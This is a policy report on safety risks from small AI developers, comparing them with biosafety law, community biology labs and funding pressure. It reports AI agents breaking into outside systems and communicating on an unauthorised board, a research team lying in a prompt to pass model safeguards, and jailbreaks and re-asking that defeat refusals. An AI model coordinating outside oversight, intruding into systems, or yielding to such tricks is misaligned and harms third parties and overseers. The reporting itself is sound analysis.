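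Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich research team posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, without telling the users. Some comments were written as if by invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. A draft paper reported that the AI's comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. The team never published the paper, so outside reviewers did not test that comparison.

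A faculty ethics committee had reviewed the Zurich plan. It considered the study exceptionally challenging, and advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the team didn't follow it. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers later began tailoring comments to individual users without consulting the committee again. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university promised stricter reviews and disclosed that it had formally warned the lead researcher.

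The Zurich team used models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as an open one from Meta. The companies' safeguards did not stop the team. A request for a persuasive comment looks much like millions of ordinary requests. The team also falsely stated in one of its prompts that the users had given informed consent. A provider that sees only the request cannot easily check such a statement, but the university could have, because it knew what the experiment was for.

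OpenClaw had no comparable institution behind it. It is an AI agent that people install on their own computers and connect to their email, files and messaging apps. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version in November 2025, when the software had a different name. Users choose which language model it runs on, either rented or open. Steinberger contributed the software that lets the model act on someone's behalf for long periods, and no law required anyone to review that software before release.

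One developer, Steinberger, created a security risk for a great many people without training a model. His agent, OpenClaw, became hugely popular within weeks in early 2026. In February the security company Koi Security reported 341 malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's public directory. Other researchers found a flaw through which a malicious link could give an attacker control of a user's agent, and the project fixed it. Outsiders could find such problems quickly because the code was public, but by then people had already connected the agent to their private accounts. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February and announced that a foundation would take over the project.

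A small group can sometimes get access to a model that most others cannot use. In November 2026, the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. The Quantum Insider reported that the company's research system found the proof on the third day of a run, using an Anthropic model that was not available to the public. The proof-checking software Lean verified the proof, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that human experts had gone through it and understood it. A theorem of this kind poses no obvious danger, but the same arrangement could give a start-up access to dangerous capabilities before any open model has them. That risk depends on whom the model's developer lets use it and how closely the developer monitors them.

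### Accidents at the richest developers

The year's best-documented accidents happened at companies with far more money and safety staff than any of these teams. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The testers' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed break-ins by their models.

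Large budgets did not prevent these accidents, but that does not show that small groups are safer. The large companies run more tests, with stronger models, so they have more chances to fail, and nobody keeps a comparable count for small groups. Money did help afterward, as OpenAI's records were good enough for METR to reconstruct what hundreds of agents had done. A three-person company that ran an open model on a poorly isolated machine might never learn that it had attacked anyone.

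Open models also helped the victim. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. He seems right about hospitals, but open models do give small security teams a tool that no provider can take away in an emergency.

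### Where large developers' safeguards still work

A group that rents a model is subject to the provider's safeguards every time it uses the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but never got past those of the Claude models they tried. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and they chose the tests, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The general difference is plausible, since a provider can improve its filters when someone finds a weakness. But monitoring and filters are much weaker against requests that look innocent, as in Zurich, and they only help if the provider is willing to use them.

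Once a group downloads a model, the developer's only safeguards are those it applied before publication. Z.ai postponed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But users who run a downloaded model can get around such controls, as CAISI noted of GLM-5.2. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few requests in AISI's tests, AISI overcame the refusals just by asking again. The most important decisions are therefore what to leave out of the training data and whether to publish a dangerous model's weights. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly did not cover open models when The Next Web described it.

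Defenders can use the months between a capability's appearance in a closed model and its appearance in open models to repair software, if the closed model's developer shares what it knows. They get no such warning if the capability appears in an open model first.

A group that trains its own specialised model, such as a biological one, isn't constrained by large developers' safeguards. But such a group may come to use other developers' general-purpose models for the work. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body of large developers, warns that non-experts could use agents to assemble new biological tools for narrow tasks, or to reproduce tools their makers had restricted. The provider of a rented model can look for warning signs across the many steps of such a project, including the code the agent runs and the data it collects,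 but if the agent runs on an open model, only the group can notice them.

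## How does biosafety law treat small laboratories?

Governments have overseen risky biology for about fifty years. A laboratory's duties usually depend on which organism it keeps, which experiment it does or who pays for the work, and seldom on its size or revenue. In the United States, a two-person company that keeps anthrax has much the same duties as a large university that does. If the company keeps tuberculosis bacteria instead and takes no federal money, it has hardly any duties under federal biosafety rules.

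American biosafety oversight developed piecemeal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), officials wrote many of the rules in response to particular events, and the resulting system combines law, grant conditions, and self-governance.

### The American layers

The Federal Select Agent Program sets the strictest rules. It covers biological agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus, anthrax and ricin, that could severely threaten public health, animals or plants. Its list had 68 entries in August 2024. The program is based on two laws that Congress passed in 2002. It is the only part of federal biosafety oversight that carries legal penalties regardless of who funds the work.

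Anyone who wants to hold a listed agent must first register, and the regulations' definition of an "entity" includes a sole proprietorship. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, summarises the requirements that come with registration. Each person with access must pass a federal security check. The laboratory must write plans for safety, security and emergencies, keep an exact inventory, train its staff every year and admit federal inspectors without notice. It must report a theft, loss or release immediately, and it can generally transfer an agent only to another registered holder, with prior approval. In 2022, 234 organisations and 8,516 people were registered.

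Small laboratories get no general reduction in these duties, which probably discourages most of them from keeping listed agents. The program's weakness is that it covers only listed agents, so a laboratory can work with a dangerous unlisted organism, even one that requires high containment, without registering. The register therefore doesn't show how many high-containment laboratories the country has.

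The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, issues the NIH Guidelines. They cover work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, which roughly means DNA or RNA that someone has spliced together or made artificially. If an institution receives NIH support for any such work, all such work there must follow the guidelines, including projects that NIH doesn't fund. An institutional biosafety committee reviews the experiments. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, the institution must report significant accidents within 30 days and the more serious exposures immediately, and since June 2025 it has had to publish the minutes of its committee's meetings.

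If a professor at an NIH-funded university uses a private donor's money to modify a virus, the university's committee must still review the experiment. No committee has to review it if the professor leaves and repeats it at a start-up funded only by investors. The NIH guidelines also exclude work on natural, unmodified pathogens, although many institutions have chosen to have their committees review that work too.

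The last layer is a manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), which describes four biosafety levels. At level 1, people work on an open bench with organisms that rarely harm healthy adults. Level 3 is for agents that can spread through the air and kill, and level 4 is for the most dangerous agents, for which there is usually no vaccine or treatment. The institution assesses the risk and chooses the level itself. The BMBL is only advice, though some federal agencies require grant recipients to follow it.

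### Where a privately funded laboratory falls through

In much of the United States, a start-up without an NIH grant could modify a common respiratory virus to see whether it can infect new kinds of cells, and no biosafety official would need to know. The virus isn't a select agent, so the company doesn't have to register. Because it has no NIH grant, it doesn't need a biosafety committee or have to follow the BMBL. General workplace-safety law still applies if it has employees, and a few places have their own rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, has regulated recombinant DNA work since 1977, whoever funds it.

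This gap extends beyond a few unusual individuals. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which found that roughly a quarter of American research on human pathogens may take place in the private sector. Much of that is presumably routine work by drug companies with safety departments. The study could not establish how much of the private research would count as high-risk if it were federally funded.

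GAO and a federal advisory board on biosecurity have both recommended extending oversight to private research in some circumstances. Opponents argue that more rules would raise costs and drive research to more permissive countries. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers about a 2024 federal policy that the government later withdrew. Participants feared instead that a rule covering only federally funded research would push work into less regulated places, at home and abroad.

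Both sides assume that researchers will move to avoid rules, and neither offers much evidence that they do. The workshop participants came from universities, medical institutes and federal laboratories, so their opinions don't show how a small private company would react. But their complaints about vague definitions and unfunded paperwork probably apply more strongly to a company with no compliance staff.

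### Britain and Germany regulate the activity

In Britain and Germany, biosafety law applies to anyone who genetically modifies microorganisms in a laboratory, regardless of who funds the work. Both countries' laws are based on the same European directive.

Under Great Britain's Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014, a laboratory must assess the risks and notify the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, before it first uses a building for genetic modification work. The regulations sort projects into four classes, with class 1 the lowest. Once the regulator has acknowledged the notification, the laboratory can start further class 1 projects without notifying it of each one. The laboratory must notify the regulator of each class 2 project and get its consent for class 3 and 4 projects.

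Germany's Genetic Engineering Act also sets stricter requirements for laboratories at higher safety levels. A laboratory at the lowest level can begin work once it has notified the authorities, while one at either of the two highest levels needs a licence. Every facility must have a qualified project leader and a biosafety officer. The act has no exemption for hobbyists, and in 2017 a federal agency warned that people who used genetic engineering kits at home could face fines of up to €50,000.

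These rules affect small laboratories mostly at the lowest risk level. A start-up working with harmless bacteria has to fill in forms and perhaps pay a fee, but it doesn't have to wait months for permission. The regulator learns from the forms that the laboratory exists. Failing to notify is an offence in itself, so officials can act against a hidden laboratory without first proving that its contents are dangerous. The rules don't stop someone from hiding a laboratory, and they cover only genetically modified organisms. Britain has separate workplace rules for employers who handle natural pathogens.

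GAO compared the United States with ten other G20 members by checking whether each member's public documents contained language similar to ten elements of good practice from the BMBL, such as risk assessment, staff training and inventory control. The comparison doesn't settle which approach is safer. Canada's documents matched all ten elements, and the European Union's matched nine and partly matched the tenth. China, India and Mexico each matched seven and partly matched three, while Japan matched none. The United Kingdom matched seven and partly matched one, but GAO found nothing comparable on biosecurity programmes or inventories for biological agents in general.

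These scores are weak evidence of how countries regulate small laboratories. GAO measured other countries against a voluntary American manual and gave no credit for making a rule binding. It also left out documents that cover only genetically modified organisms, which is largely why Japan scored zero, and it didn't examine enforcement. A country could therefore score low even if its law covered every small laboratory that modifies microbes. Germany has no separate score because GAO treated it as covered by the EU's documents.

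### The Reedley and Las Vegas laboratories

In December 2022, a code-enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of the wall of a warehouse that the city believed was empty. The warehouse contained an unlicensed laboratory. In *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity*, Howell (2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) identified at least 20 infectious agents there, including HIV, tuberculosis and the deadliest form of malaria. A House of Representatives committee later criticised the CDC for relying on labels instead of testing the samples, so the contents of some vials remain uncertain. One freezer was labelled "Ebola", but the label alone is not evidence of the virus.

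The operator, Jia Bei Zhu, also used the building to package counterfeit pregnancy and Covid-19 tests. Federal prosecutors charged him in October 2023, at first with distributing misbranded medical tests and lying to the Food and Drug Administration. They had little biosafety law to use, because HIV, tuberculosis and malaria are not select agents and the laboratory had no federal grant that the government could withdraw.

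Early in 2026, officials found a second suspected laboratory in a Las Vegas house that Zhu owned, after several visitors reported becoming "deathly ill". Investigators found laboratory equipment and refrigerators holding vials of unknown liquids, and sent more than 1,000 samples to a federal forensic laboratory. In March the FBI announced that many of the materials had degraded in poor storage, which limited its ability to identify the agents. Howell writes that Zhu apparently kept this laboratory running from custody, where he had been since 2023. But the degraded samples are at least as consistent with an abandoned stockpile as with a working laboratory, and Howell's account doesn't establish what made the visitors ill.

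Zhu's conviction in the Reedley case may not be final. A court postponed his sentencing in August 2026 and allowed a motion for a new trial, according to ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026). KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reported another delay on 27 October.

The evidence about Zhu's purpose is much weaker than the evidence that the Reedley laboratory existed. The House committee alleged that Zhu had chaired state-controlled companies in China and had received more than $1.3 million in unexplained transfers from Chinese banks. Howell suggests that the two sites could have been test beds for biological weapons developed with AI, but gives no evidence that anyone used AI at either. The committee concluded that the agents at Reedley didn't fit a Chinese weapons programme, because they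 were unlikely to cause mass casualties. Howell disputes this reasoning but accepts that Zhu may simply be an opportunistic criminal.

Officials learned of the two sites through a stray hose and some sick visitors. Because both sites had the same owner, they can't show how many unlicensed laboratories there are. Howell reports that Zhu and his associates bought pathogens from accredited American suppliers. Those suppliers presumably had sales records that could have revealed the Reedley laboratory earlier, but no general rule required them to report sales of agents that weren't on the select agent list. Zhu had entered the country under a false name, so a British-style duty to notify would probably not have made him come forward. Requiring suppliers to report sales might have worked better.

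### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the May executive order that withdrew the 2024 policy, seemed likely to close part of the gap. It required the White House's science office to develop and implement a strategy for research without federal funding. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier policies had not covered this research. *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain of Function Research*, a summary by the law firm Lathrop GPM, says the aim is to "govern, limit and track" it.

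The policy on high-risk life sciences research that followed in July 2026 did not do this. According to the full text, which ASPR published, it binds researchers who receive or apply for federal life sciences money, their institutions, and the agencies that fund them. According to a footnote, stopping dangerous gain-of-function research at every American organisation would take a new statute. The policy leaves private research to a working group that will "explore" further action.

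The policy "strongly encourages" laboratories without federal funding to set up equivalent oversight, and warns that failing to do so may affect their later eligibility for federal funding and contracts. This gives a start-up some reason to comply if it hopes for a government grant next year, but almost none if it expects to rely on investment.

Small groups that take federal money get no exemption. The policy's definition of a research institution includes a sole proprietorship. Before applying for funds, a lead researcher must attest in writing whether the project is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research. A new federal review body can audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. A researcher or institution that answers falsely or fails to report dangerous work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

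The policy also requires review committees of at least five expert members with no conflict of interest, but it is unclear which institutions need one. One passage requires a committee only at institutions whose federally funded research could become dangerous gain-of-function research. Another requires one at every institution with any federal life sciences funding within 180 days (by 16 January 2027). Under the second passage, a four-person company with a small grant for harmless work would have to recruit outsiders to fill its committee. Funding agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance on roles and review standards.

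For biological AI models, the policy's full text sets two limits on the exception for purely computational research. The exception doesn't apply if a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns takes part, or once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent designed by software. The policy also counts bioinformatics as life sciences research, and institutions with federal life sciences money must evaluate all their life sciences research against the policy's definitions. A university team that trains a model on virus sequences may therefore have to consider, at least briefly, whether its project fits those definitions. It usually won't, but this requirement is closer to a routine check on such projects than anything in the frontier AI laws.

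A month later, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the NIH Guidelines with a policy that would cover laboratory research with almost any biological hazard to people, including natural pathogens and toxins. The policy would apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH funding, even if the funding is for something else. If a small company had one NIH grant to write software, it would also have to follow the policy in its privately funded virus experiments.

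The draft would relax some rules for low-risk work. One committee member could approve certain routine experiments on the committee's behalf, which the present guidelines forbid (NIH, 2026). That should help small institutions most. The rules would also no longer cover genetically modified plants, or plant diseases that don't affect people. But institutions would have to post their incident reports on a public website, including reports of minor incidents that they don't have to send to NIH.

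NIH's draft policy would still not cover laboratories that receive no NIH money. NIH asked for ideas on encouraging them to comply voluntarily, and later sections of the draft could not compel them to comply without a change in the law. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

| Rule | What triggers it | Binds a privately funded laboratory? | Main gap |
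|---|---|---|---|
| Select Agent Program | Holding a listed agent or toxin | Yes | Dangerous agents that are not on the list |
| NIH Guidelines | Recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA work, plus NIH support for such work | No | Private laboratories; natural pathogens |
| BMBL | Nothing, unless a funder requires it | No | Anyone who ignores the advice |
| July 2026 policy | Federal life sciences money, plus risky research | No, only encouraged | Private laboratories; most purely computational work |
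| NIH draft of August 2026 | Any NIH money, plus work with a biohazard | No | Institutions without NIH money; plant research |
| British and German rules | Genetic modification | Yes | Natural pathogens, which need separate rules |

### What carries over to AI

Biosafety law's most useful idea for AI is to scale duties to the risk of the work and apply them to developers of any size. Frontier AI laws mostly protect small developers by not covering them. German law covers everyone who does genetic engineering, but requires little more than a notification from a laboratory whose work is harmless. An AI regulator could likewise ask for a short notification from anyone training a model for a sensitive purpose. That would work only if the law defined the purpose clearly enough for a three-person team to know whether it was covered.

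Agencies that attach biosafety conditions to public funding could easily do the same for the university teams that build most biological AI models. They could ask about a model's release on the same form they use to ask about a virus. These conditions would not cover the privately funded groups that biosafety rules miss now.

Lists of dangerous agents are a poor model for regulating AI. Anthrax is dangerous in any laboratory, and a test can identify it. It is much harder to tell what an AI model can do from its name and size, and a few days of fine-tuning can change its abilities. Even in biology, critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service object that a list "assumes that we already know what to worry about". The July 2026 policy moves away from lists for a similar reason and defines dangerous research by its outcomes. Dangerous models could likewise be defined by what they help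 someone achieve, but that approach relies heavily on researchers to judge their own work honestly. A list of sensitive training data might be easier to check, since a team knows whether it used sequences from viruses that infect people.

AI development also mostly lacks physical premises. A biological laboratory needs freezers, deliveries, waste disposal and, in Reedley, a water supply, and any of these can reveal it. A group that trains a large model also leaves traces, at least in the billing records of a cloud company, which is in much the same position as the firms that sold Zhu his pathogens. A group that fine-tunes a downloaded model on a gaming computer leaves almost no traces, and an inspector who visited would find an ordinary room.

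The timing of the danger also differs. In a virus laboratory it begins when someone handles the organism, so officials concentrate on the experiment and its containment. A biological AI model does little harm on the team's own machine, and the risk to outsiders rises sharply when the team publishes the weights. The nearest equivalent in biosafety law is the transfer of a select agent, which needs advance approval. But officials can check the one named recipient of a transfer, while anyone can download published weights.

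## How do community biology laboratories govern themselves?

Community biology, also called DIYbio, is biological work by amateurs and independent scientists in shared or home laboratories. Little American biosafety law applies to a community laboratory that takes no federal money and keeps no listed agents. Community biologists have written codes of conduct, recruited outside advisers and set up committees that can refuse an experiment. Their record is a useful precedent for independent AI developers, who also have little money and often no institution to answer to.

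### From garages to shared laboratories

In 2005 Rob Carlson, a professional researcher, described in *Wired* how he had built a laboratory in his garage with equipment from the internet. Jason Bobe and Mackenzie Cowell founded DIYbio.org, a website and mailing list, in 2008. *Seven Myths & Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013) reports that the recession that followed brought in skilled people from other fields, while shrinking biotechnology companies sold their used equipment cheaply on eBay. Hobbyists who had worked in kitchens began to pool their money and rent premises. According to *The Scientist*, the first community laboratory in the United States was Genspace, which opened in Brooklyn in 2010. Such laboratories live on membership fees, donations and paid classes.

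Nobody has a reliable count of community biology laboratories. In 2022, *Submission of Evidence for the UK's Biological Security Strategy*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, gave a figure of over 160 active groups worldwide. DIYbiosphere, DIYbio.org's public database, lists 64 community laboratories and over 30 other groups. Some groups have no laboratory and meet in libraries or pubs, which may explain part of the difference. Lists also go out of date. For *Make your own laboratory*, Eireiner (2025) interviewed 23 DIY biologists in Canada, Britain and Germany and found dozens of unanswered messages on the social media pages of laboratories that some members call "zombie spaces".

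### Codes, experts and a handbook

DIYbio.org organised two congresses in 2011, in London and San Francisco, and the participants at each drafted a code. The two codes in *DIYbio Code of Ethics* are very short, with seven principles in the North American one and ten in the European one. Both include transparency, open access, education and peaceful purposes, and the safety principle in each reads, in full, "Adopt safe practices". Only the European code says that members should remain accountable for upholding it. Neither code includes a penalty or names anyone to judge a breach, and nobody has formally revised either since.

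Todd Kuiken, who ran the workshops with Bobe, explained in Scientific American's *Should We Fear DIY Biologists' Use of Cutting-Edge Gene-Editing Technology?* (2016) that the two believed rules would work only if the groups developed and agreed on them together. That left out people who belonged to no group. *Report on Governing Amateur Biology and Codes of Ethics* (Bobe, 2013) started a mailing-list discussion in which one member asked how "delegates" could represent unaffiliated individuals. Bobe conceded that "participants" was a better word.

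A service called Ask a Biosafety Expert, launched in January 2013, supplied some of the practical detail missing from the codes. Anyone could submit a question online. A committee of volunteer biosafety professionals, many of them university biosafety officers, met to discuss it and published the answer. The service's archive page, *Ask a Biosafety Expert*, lists a grant from the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, and support from the Sloan Foundation.

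According to DIYbio.org's *Safety* page, the service ran for several years and then closed. In the closure notice, DIYbio.org thanks the volunteers and refers people to their local university or a professional association, but gives no reason for closing. The Wilson Center's support seems to date from 2013 and 2014, and Kuiken still described the service as open in 2016, so lack of money, the most obvious explanation, doesn't fit the timing very well. The volunteers may have run out of time.

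The most detailed guidance is a handbook of about 250 pages, with protocols and recommendations for community laboratories. Seven authors, including biosafety specialists, released it in October 2020 with funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Genspace's *Community Biology Biosafety Handbook Portal* labels it a beta draft and describes it as a living document that a body of community members will eventually manage.

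### Who can refuse an experiment?

Shared laboratories have more power over their members than any code of conduct does, because they control the premises. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson et al., 2014) describes the rules at BioCurious, a community laboratory in Silicon Valley. Everyone who worked in its wet laboratory had to take a safety orientation, whatever their education or experience. Members could work with organisms on an approved list, but to use anything else they had to ask a safety committee, which could approve, modify or reject the experiment. Genspace, another community laboratory, recruited an outside board from universities, government and industry in December 2011 to answer safety questions and carry out reviews. These bodies work much like a university's biosafety committee, except that the laboratory chooses to have one and can abolish it.

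The International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM) has similar power over its entrants. Student and community teams compete to build genetically engineered systems, and each must describe its project's risks on a safety form. iGEM publishes a list of low-risk organisms and genetic parts that teams can use freely. A team needs permission to use most other things and must not release engineered organisms outside the laboratory. iGEM can disqualify a team that breaks the rules.

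A list of this kind works best for hazards that the organisers have foreseen. Kolodziejczyk and Malone (2018) raise a safety concern about a team that tried and failed to build a gene drive in 2016. A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit, so it can spread through a wild population. After the attempt, iGEM required special permission for work on gene drives.

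Just One Giant Lab (JOGL), an online platform for open science, had no premises to control. When volunteers joined its Covid-19 projects in large numbers in early 2020, some proposed collecting samples that could have brought the virus into their laboratories. JOGL quickly appointed a ten-member biosafety board, which published 15 pages of guidelines. Most of the board wanted only to advise. Some members doubted that they had any authority over strangers, and others worried about liability if a project they had approved hurt someone.

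Later that year, a group that had published instructions for a home-made Covid-19 vaccine asked about joining JOGL. The board was no longer active, but JOGL's leaders and two of its members met the group, which did not join the platform. Two people involved thought the guidelines' limits on human testing had made it easier to refuse. The refusal did not stop the group from working elsewhere.

JOGL also gave small grants, and applicants had to tick a box promising to follow the guidelines. In interviews the next year, nine of 12 project members knew the guidelines existed. Eight of those nine had received a grant, and the three who didn't know about them had not. The sample is tiny, and none of the 12 mentioned using the guidelines. Still, some people seem to have learned about the guidelines through the grant condition who might not have found them on a website.

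Grushkin and colleagues reported that most directors of community laboratories in the United States had also established relationships with their FBI counterparts, and BBC Science Focus' *Welcome to Gene Club* describes visits by government agents. These contacts give a director someone to call about a worrying member, but they are a poor substitute for a safety inspection, since an agent looking for terrorists may not notice a badly maintained safety cabinet.

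### What the surveys found

The Wilson Center published the first survey of the community biology movement in 2013, with 359 respondents, 82% of them in the United States. Only 8% worked exclusively at home, and the report concluded that the other 92% worked in "group spaces", a category that included university, company and government laboratories. Of the 267 respondents who said where they worked, 199 (about three-quarters) used a community laboratory or a hackerspace, which is a shared workshop for electronics and other projects. About a quarter did at least some work at home.

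Most respondents did simple experiments. About 45% had added a gene to bacteria in the previous two years, and 13% had synthesised a gene. Nearly all worked with organisms that do not cause disease. About 6% (12 of 210) had used material that requires the second of the four biosafety levels, mostly human cells, which can carry infections.

The results favor the movement's defenders, but there are reasons to discount them somewhat. Vice points out that the respondents came from DIYbio.org and other community message boards, and that the lead author, Daniel Grushkin, had founded Genspace. Someone who worked alone and avoided attention probably would not have seen the survey, let alone admitted to keeping pathogens. Grushkin and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could know what every member was doing.

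Eireiner's *DIY Biology* (2025) reports data from a follow-up survey conducted between March and November 2021. Of the 154 participants, 124 finished it, and Eireiner does not claim that they represent the whole DIY biology movement. About 92% had at least some college education, and 76% held or were studying for a degree in the natural sciences. Brookings' *Do-it-yourself biology shows safety risks of an open innovation movement* (2017) said that most DIY biologists had little or no formal training in safety and ethics, but gave no figures. Both could be right, because people can finish a biology degree without learning how to run a laboratory safely.

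### Does the policy debate ignore self-regulation?

In *Biosafety in DIY-bio laboratories* (2021), Sundaram argues that policymakers discuss "garage biology" as if nobody supervised it, and overlook both the regulations that already apply to some laboratories and the rules that members enforce on each other. Sundaram wants policymakers to treat community laboratories as a legitimate part of science and to pay attention to their norms. In its summary of the article, CSER asks whether an unregulated activity must be unsafe, and whether official oversight necessarily makes practice safer.

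Canada comes closest to what Sundaram recommends. Its Public Health Agency hosted national summits for DIY biologists in 2016 and 2020 and relies largely on the communities to regulate themselves. The Canadians whom Eireiner interviewed praised the agency warmly, partly because it had added no new rules, so their approval is better evidence of good relations than of safety.

The most serious objection to self-governance concerns people outside the shared laboratories. In 2017 Josiah Zayner, an American biohacker, publicly injected himself with gene-editing material meant to make his muscles grow, and community biologists could do little except say that he did not speak for them. A laboratory can expel a reckless member, who can then carry on at home, where nobody will notice a mistake. However, Eireiner found that home laboratories were common in Canada and that their owners discussed them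 openly.

Self-governance also depends on short grants and unpaid work. Outside money paid for the expert service, the handbook and a three-day biosafety course in 2019. JOGL's board had stopped meeting within the year. Keeping a code on a website costs little, but someone has to answer questions and update protocols. A regulator's budget can shrink too, but the legal duty remains.

AI may weaken the protection that comes from the difficulty of the work. Jefferson and colleagues argue that even basic experiments require hands-on skill that amateurs struggle to acquire. This difficulty also leads beginners to join shared laboratories. One Canadian told Eireiner that people have to be part of the community to succeed, and argued against further gatekeeping on that basis. If a chatbot could replace the help of experienced members, a beginner would have less reason to work where others could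 watch. The randomised trial with laboratory novices suggests that models from mid-2025 could not replace that help, but models have improved a great deal since.

*Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation*, a 2023 legal review, collects several calls for stronger oversight, including one for a "binding" approach to safety, but concludes that the existing framework "appears to be adequate at this time", partly because government agencies already regulate what experimenters try to sell. That seems a fair judgement for simple hobbyist experiments, such as making bacteria glow. It depends on the experiments staying simple and on whether a lack of reported accidents is good evidence of safety.

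### Did notification rules shrink Britain's community laboratories?

British community biology peaked around 2016 and 2017, according to one of Eireiner's interviewees, and several laboratories have since closed. By 2022 only two, in London and Cambridge, had the official notifications needed for genetic modification. The current notification rules date from 2014, but that timing alone doesn't show that they caused the decline.

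The notification rule cannot by itself explain why growth turned into decline, because it was in force during both. London Hackspace's *Biohacking/Genetic modification/Regulations 2000 summary* shows that the previous regulations already required people to notify the government, and wait for an acknowledgement, before doing genetic modification in a new location. The requirement therefore applied when London Biohackspace opened in 2011 and throughout the years of growth.

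Organisers gave Eireiner other reasons, including rising rents, too little funding, overworked volunteers and a collapse in membership during the pandemic. MadLab in Manchester stopped its biology work because other opportunities came up. Organisers hardly mentioned the regulator, and most interviewees had never heard from it. Comparison with other countries doesn't support the theory either. Germany's rules are at least as strict, yet its groups kept going, often by organising online, while a community laboratory in Canada, where rules are permissive, closed its premises in 2022.

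The rules may still have kept the movement small. The British organiser who said that no policy had been a barrier to their laboratory also complained that genetic modification rules prevent people from starting at home, as some Americans do. Both can be true, because an established laboratory can handle paperwork that would deter a beginner. With fewer beginners, a laboratory may find it harder to replace the members and volunteers it loses. Eireiner interviewed only seven people in Britain, all active enough to be found, so the study cannot show how many others gave up before starting.

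### Would the same approach work for independent AI developers?

Self-governance in community biology has relied on shared premises, a limited number of suppliers and a reputation that members wanted to protect. Few independent AI developers share premises. A programmer who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home has no colleagues nearby who might ask what the model is for. Public code is a partial substitute because strangers can inspect it, but OpenClaw showed that thousands of people may install a program before anyone finds its flaws.

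Suppliers matter more. A BioCurious director told BBC Science Focus that no company would sell someone the genes to build Ebola. That was too confident, because AI-redesigned sequences have since got past screening software, but a DNA company still sees each order. Companies that rent out AI models are in a similar position, but open weights remove this check. Unlike a biologist who runs out of enzymes, someone who has downloaded a model never has to go back to a supplier, and copying the model costs almost nothing.

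Concern for reputation restrains only some AI developers. The Wilson Center attributes much of DIYbio's work on ethics to its need to prove itself during a public debate over whether it was a threat. Community biologists knew that a newspaper story about one reckless person would harm all of them. Independent AI developers have no comparable shared reputation. A university team or a start-up looking for investors has a reputation to lose, but an anonymous developer who strips the safeguards from an open model may gain admirers by doing so.

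The stakes were also low in most community laboratories, where a failure of self-governance would usually have meant a spill of harmless bacteria. An AI developer can start from a downloaded model that already has dangerous abilities, so even a few people who ignored the rules could do much more damage. JOGL's grants and iGEM's entry rules are probably the easiest measures to copy, because they don't depend on a physical workspace or on goodwill. Anyone who gives small AI teams money, computing time or a prize could ask for a safety review in return, although a team that needs none of these could still refuse.

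## Do organisations short of money have more accidents?

Community biologists' safety services often lasted only as long as a grant or a few volunteers' willingness to run them. If small AI groups also skimp on safety because they are short of money, lack of money is itself a danger. There seem to be no figures on this for AI developers, but economists have studied for about forty years whether factories, mines, airlines and hospitals have more accidents when money is short.

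Most of these studies examine whether funding pressure raises the incident rate, which is the number of accidents divided by a measure of activity, such as hours worked. Funding pressure is a shortage of cash or credit that forces an organisation to choose between safety and other spending.

### Why safety spending is easy to cut

Companies spend money on safety when they replace worn parts, train and supervise staff, or stop a machine for repairs. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, point out that this spending takes a long time to produce benefits, which are hard to measure because they are largely accidents that don't happen. A manager who cancels a training course saves the money this month and may see no harm for years. After an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, federal investigators partly blamed a decision, made under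 pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

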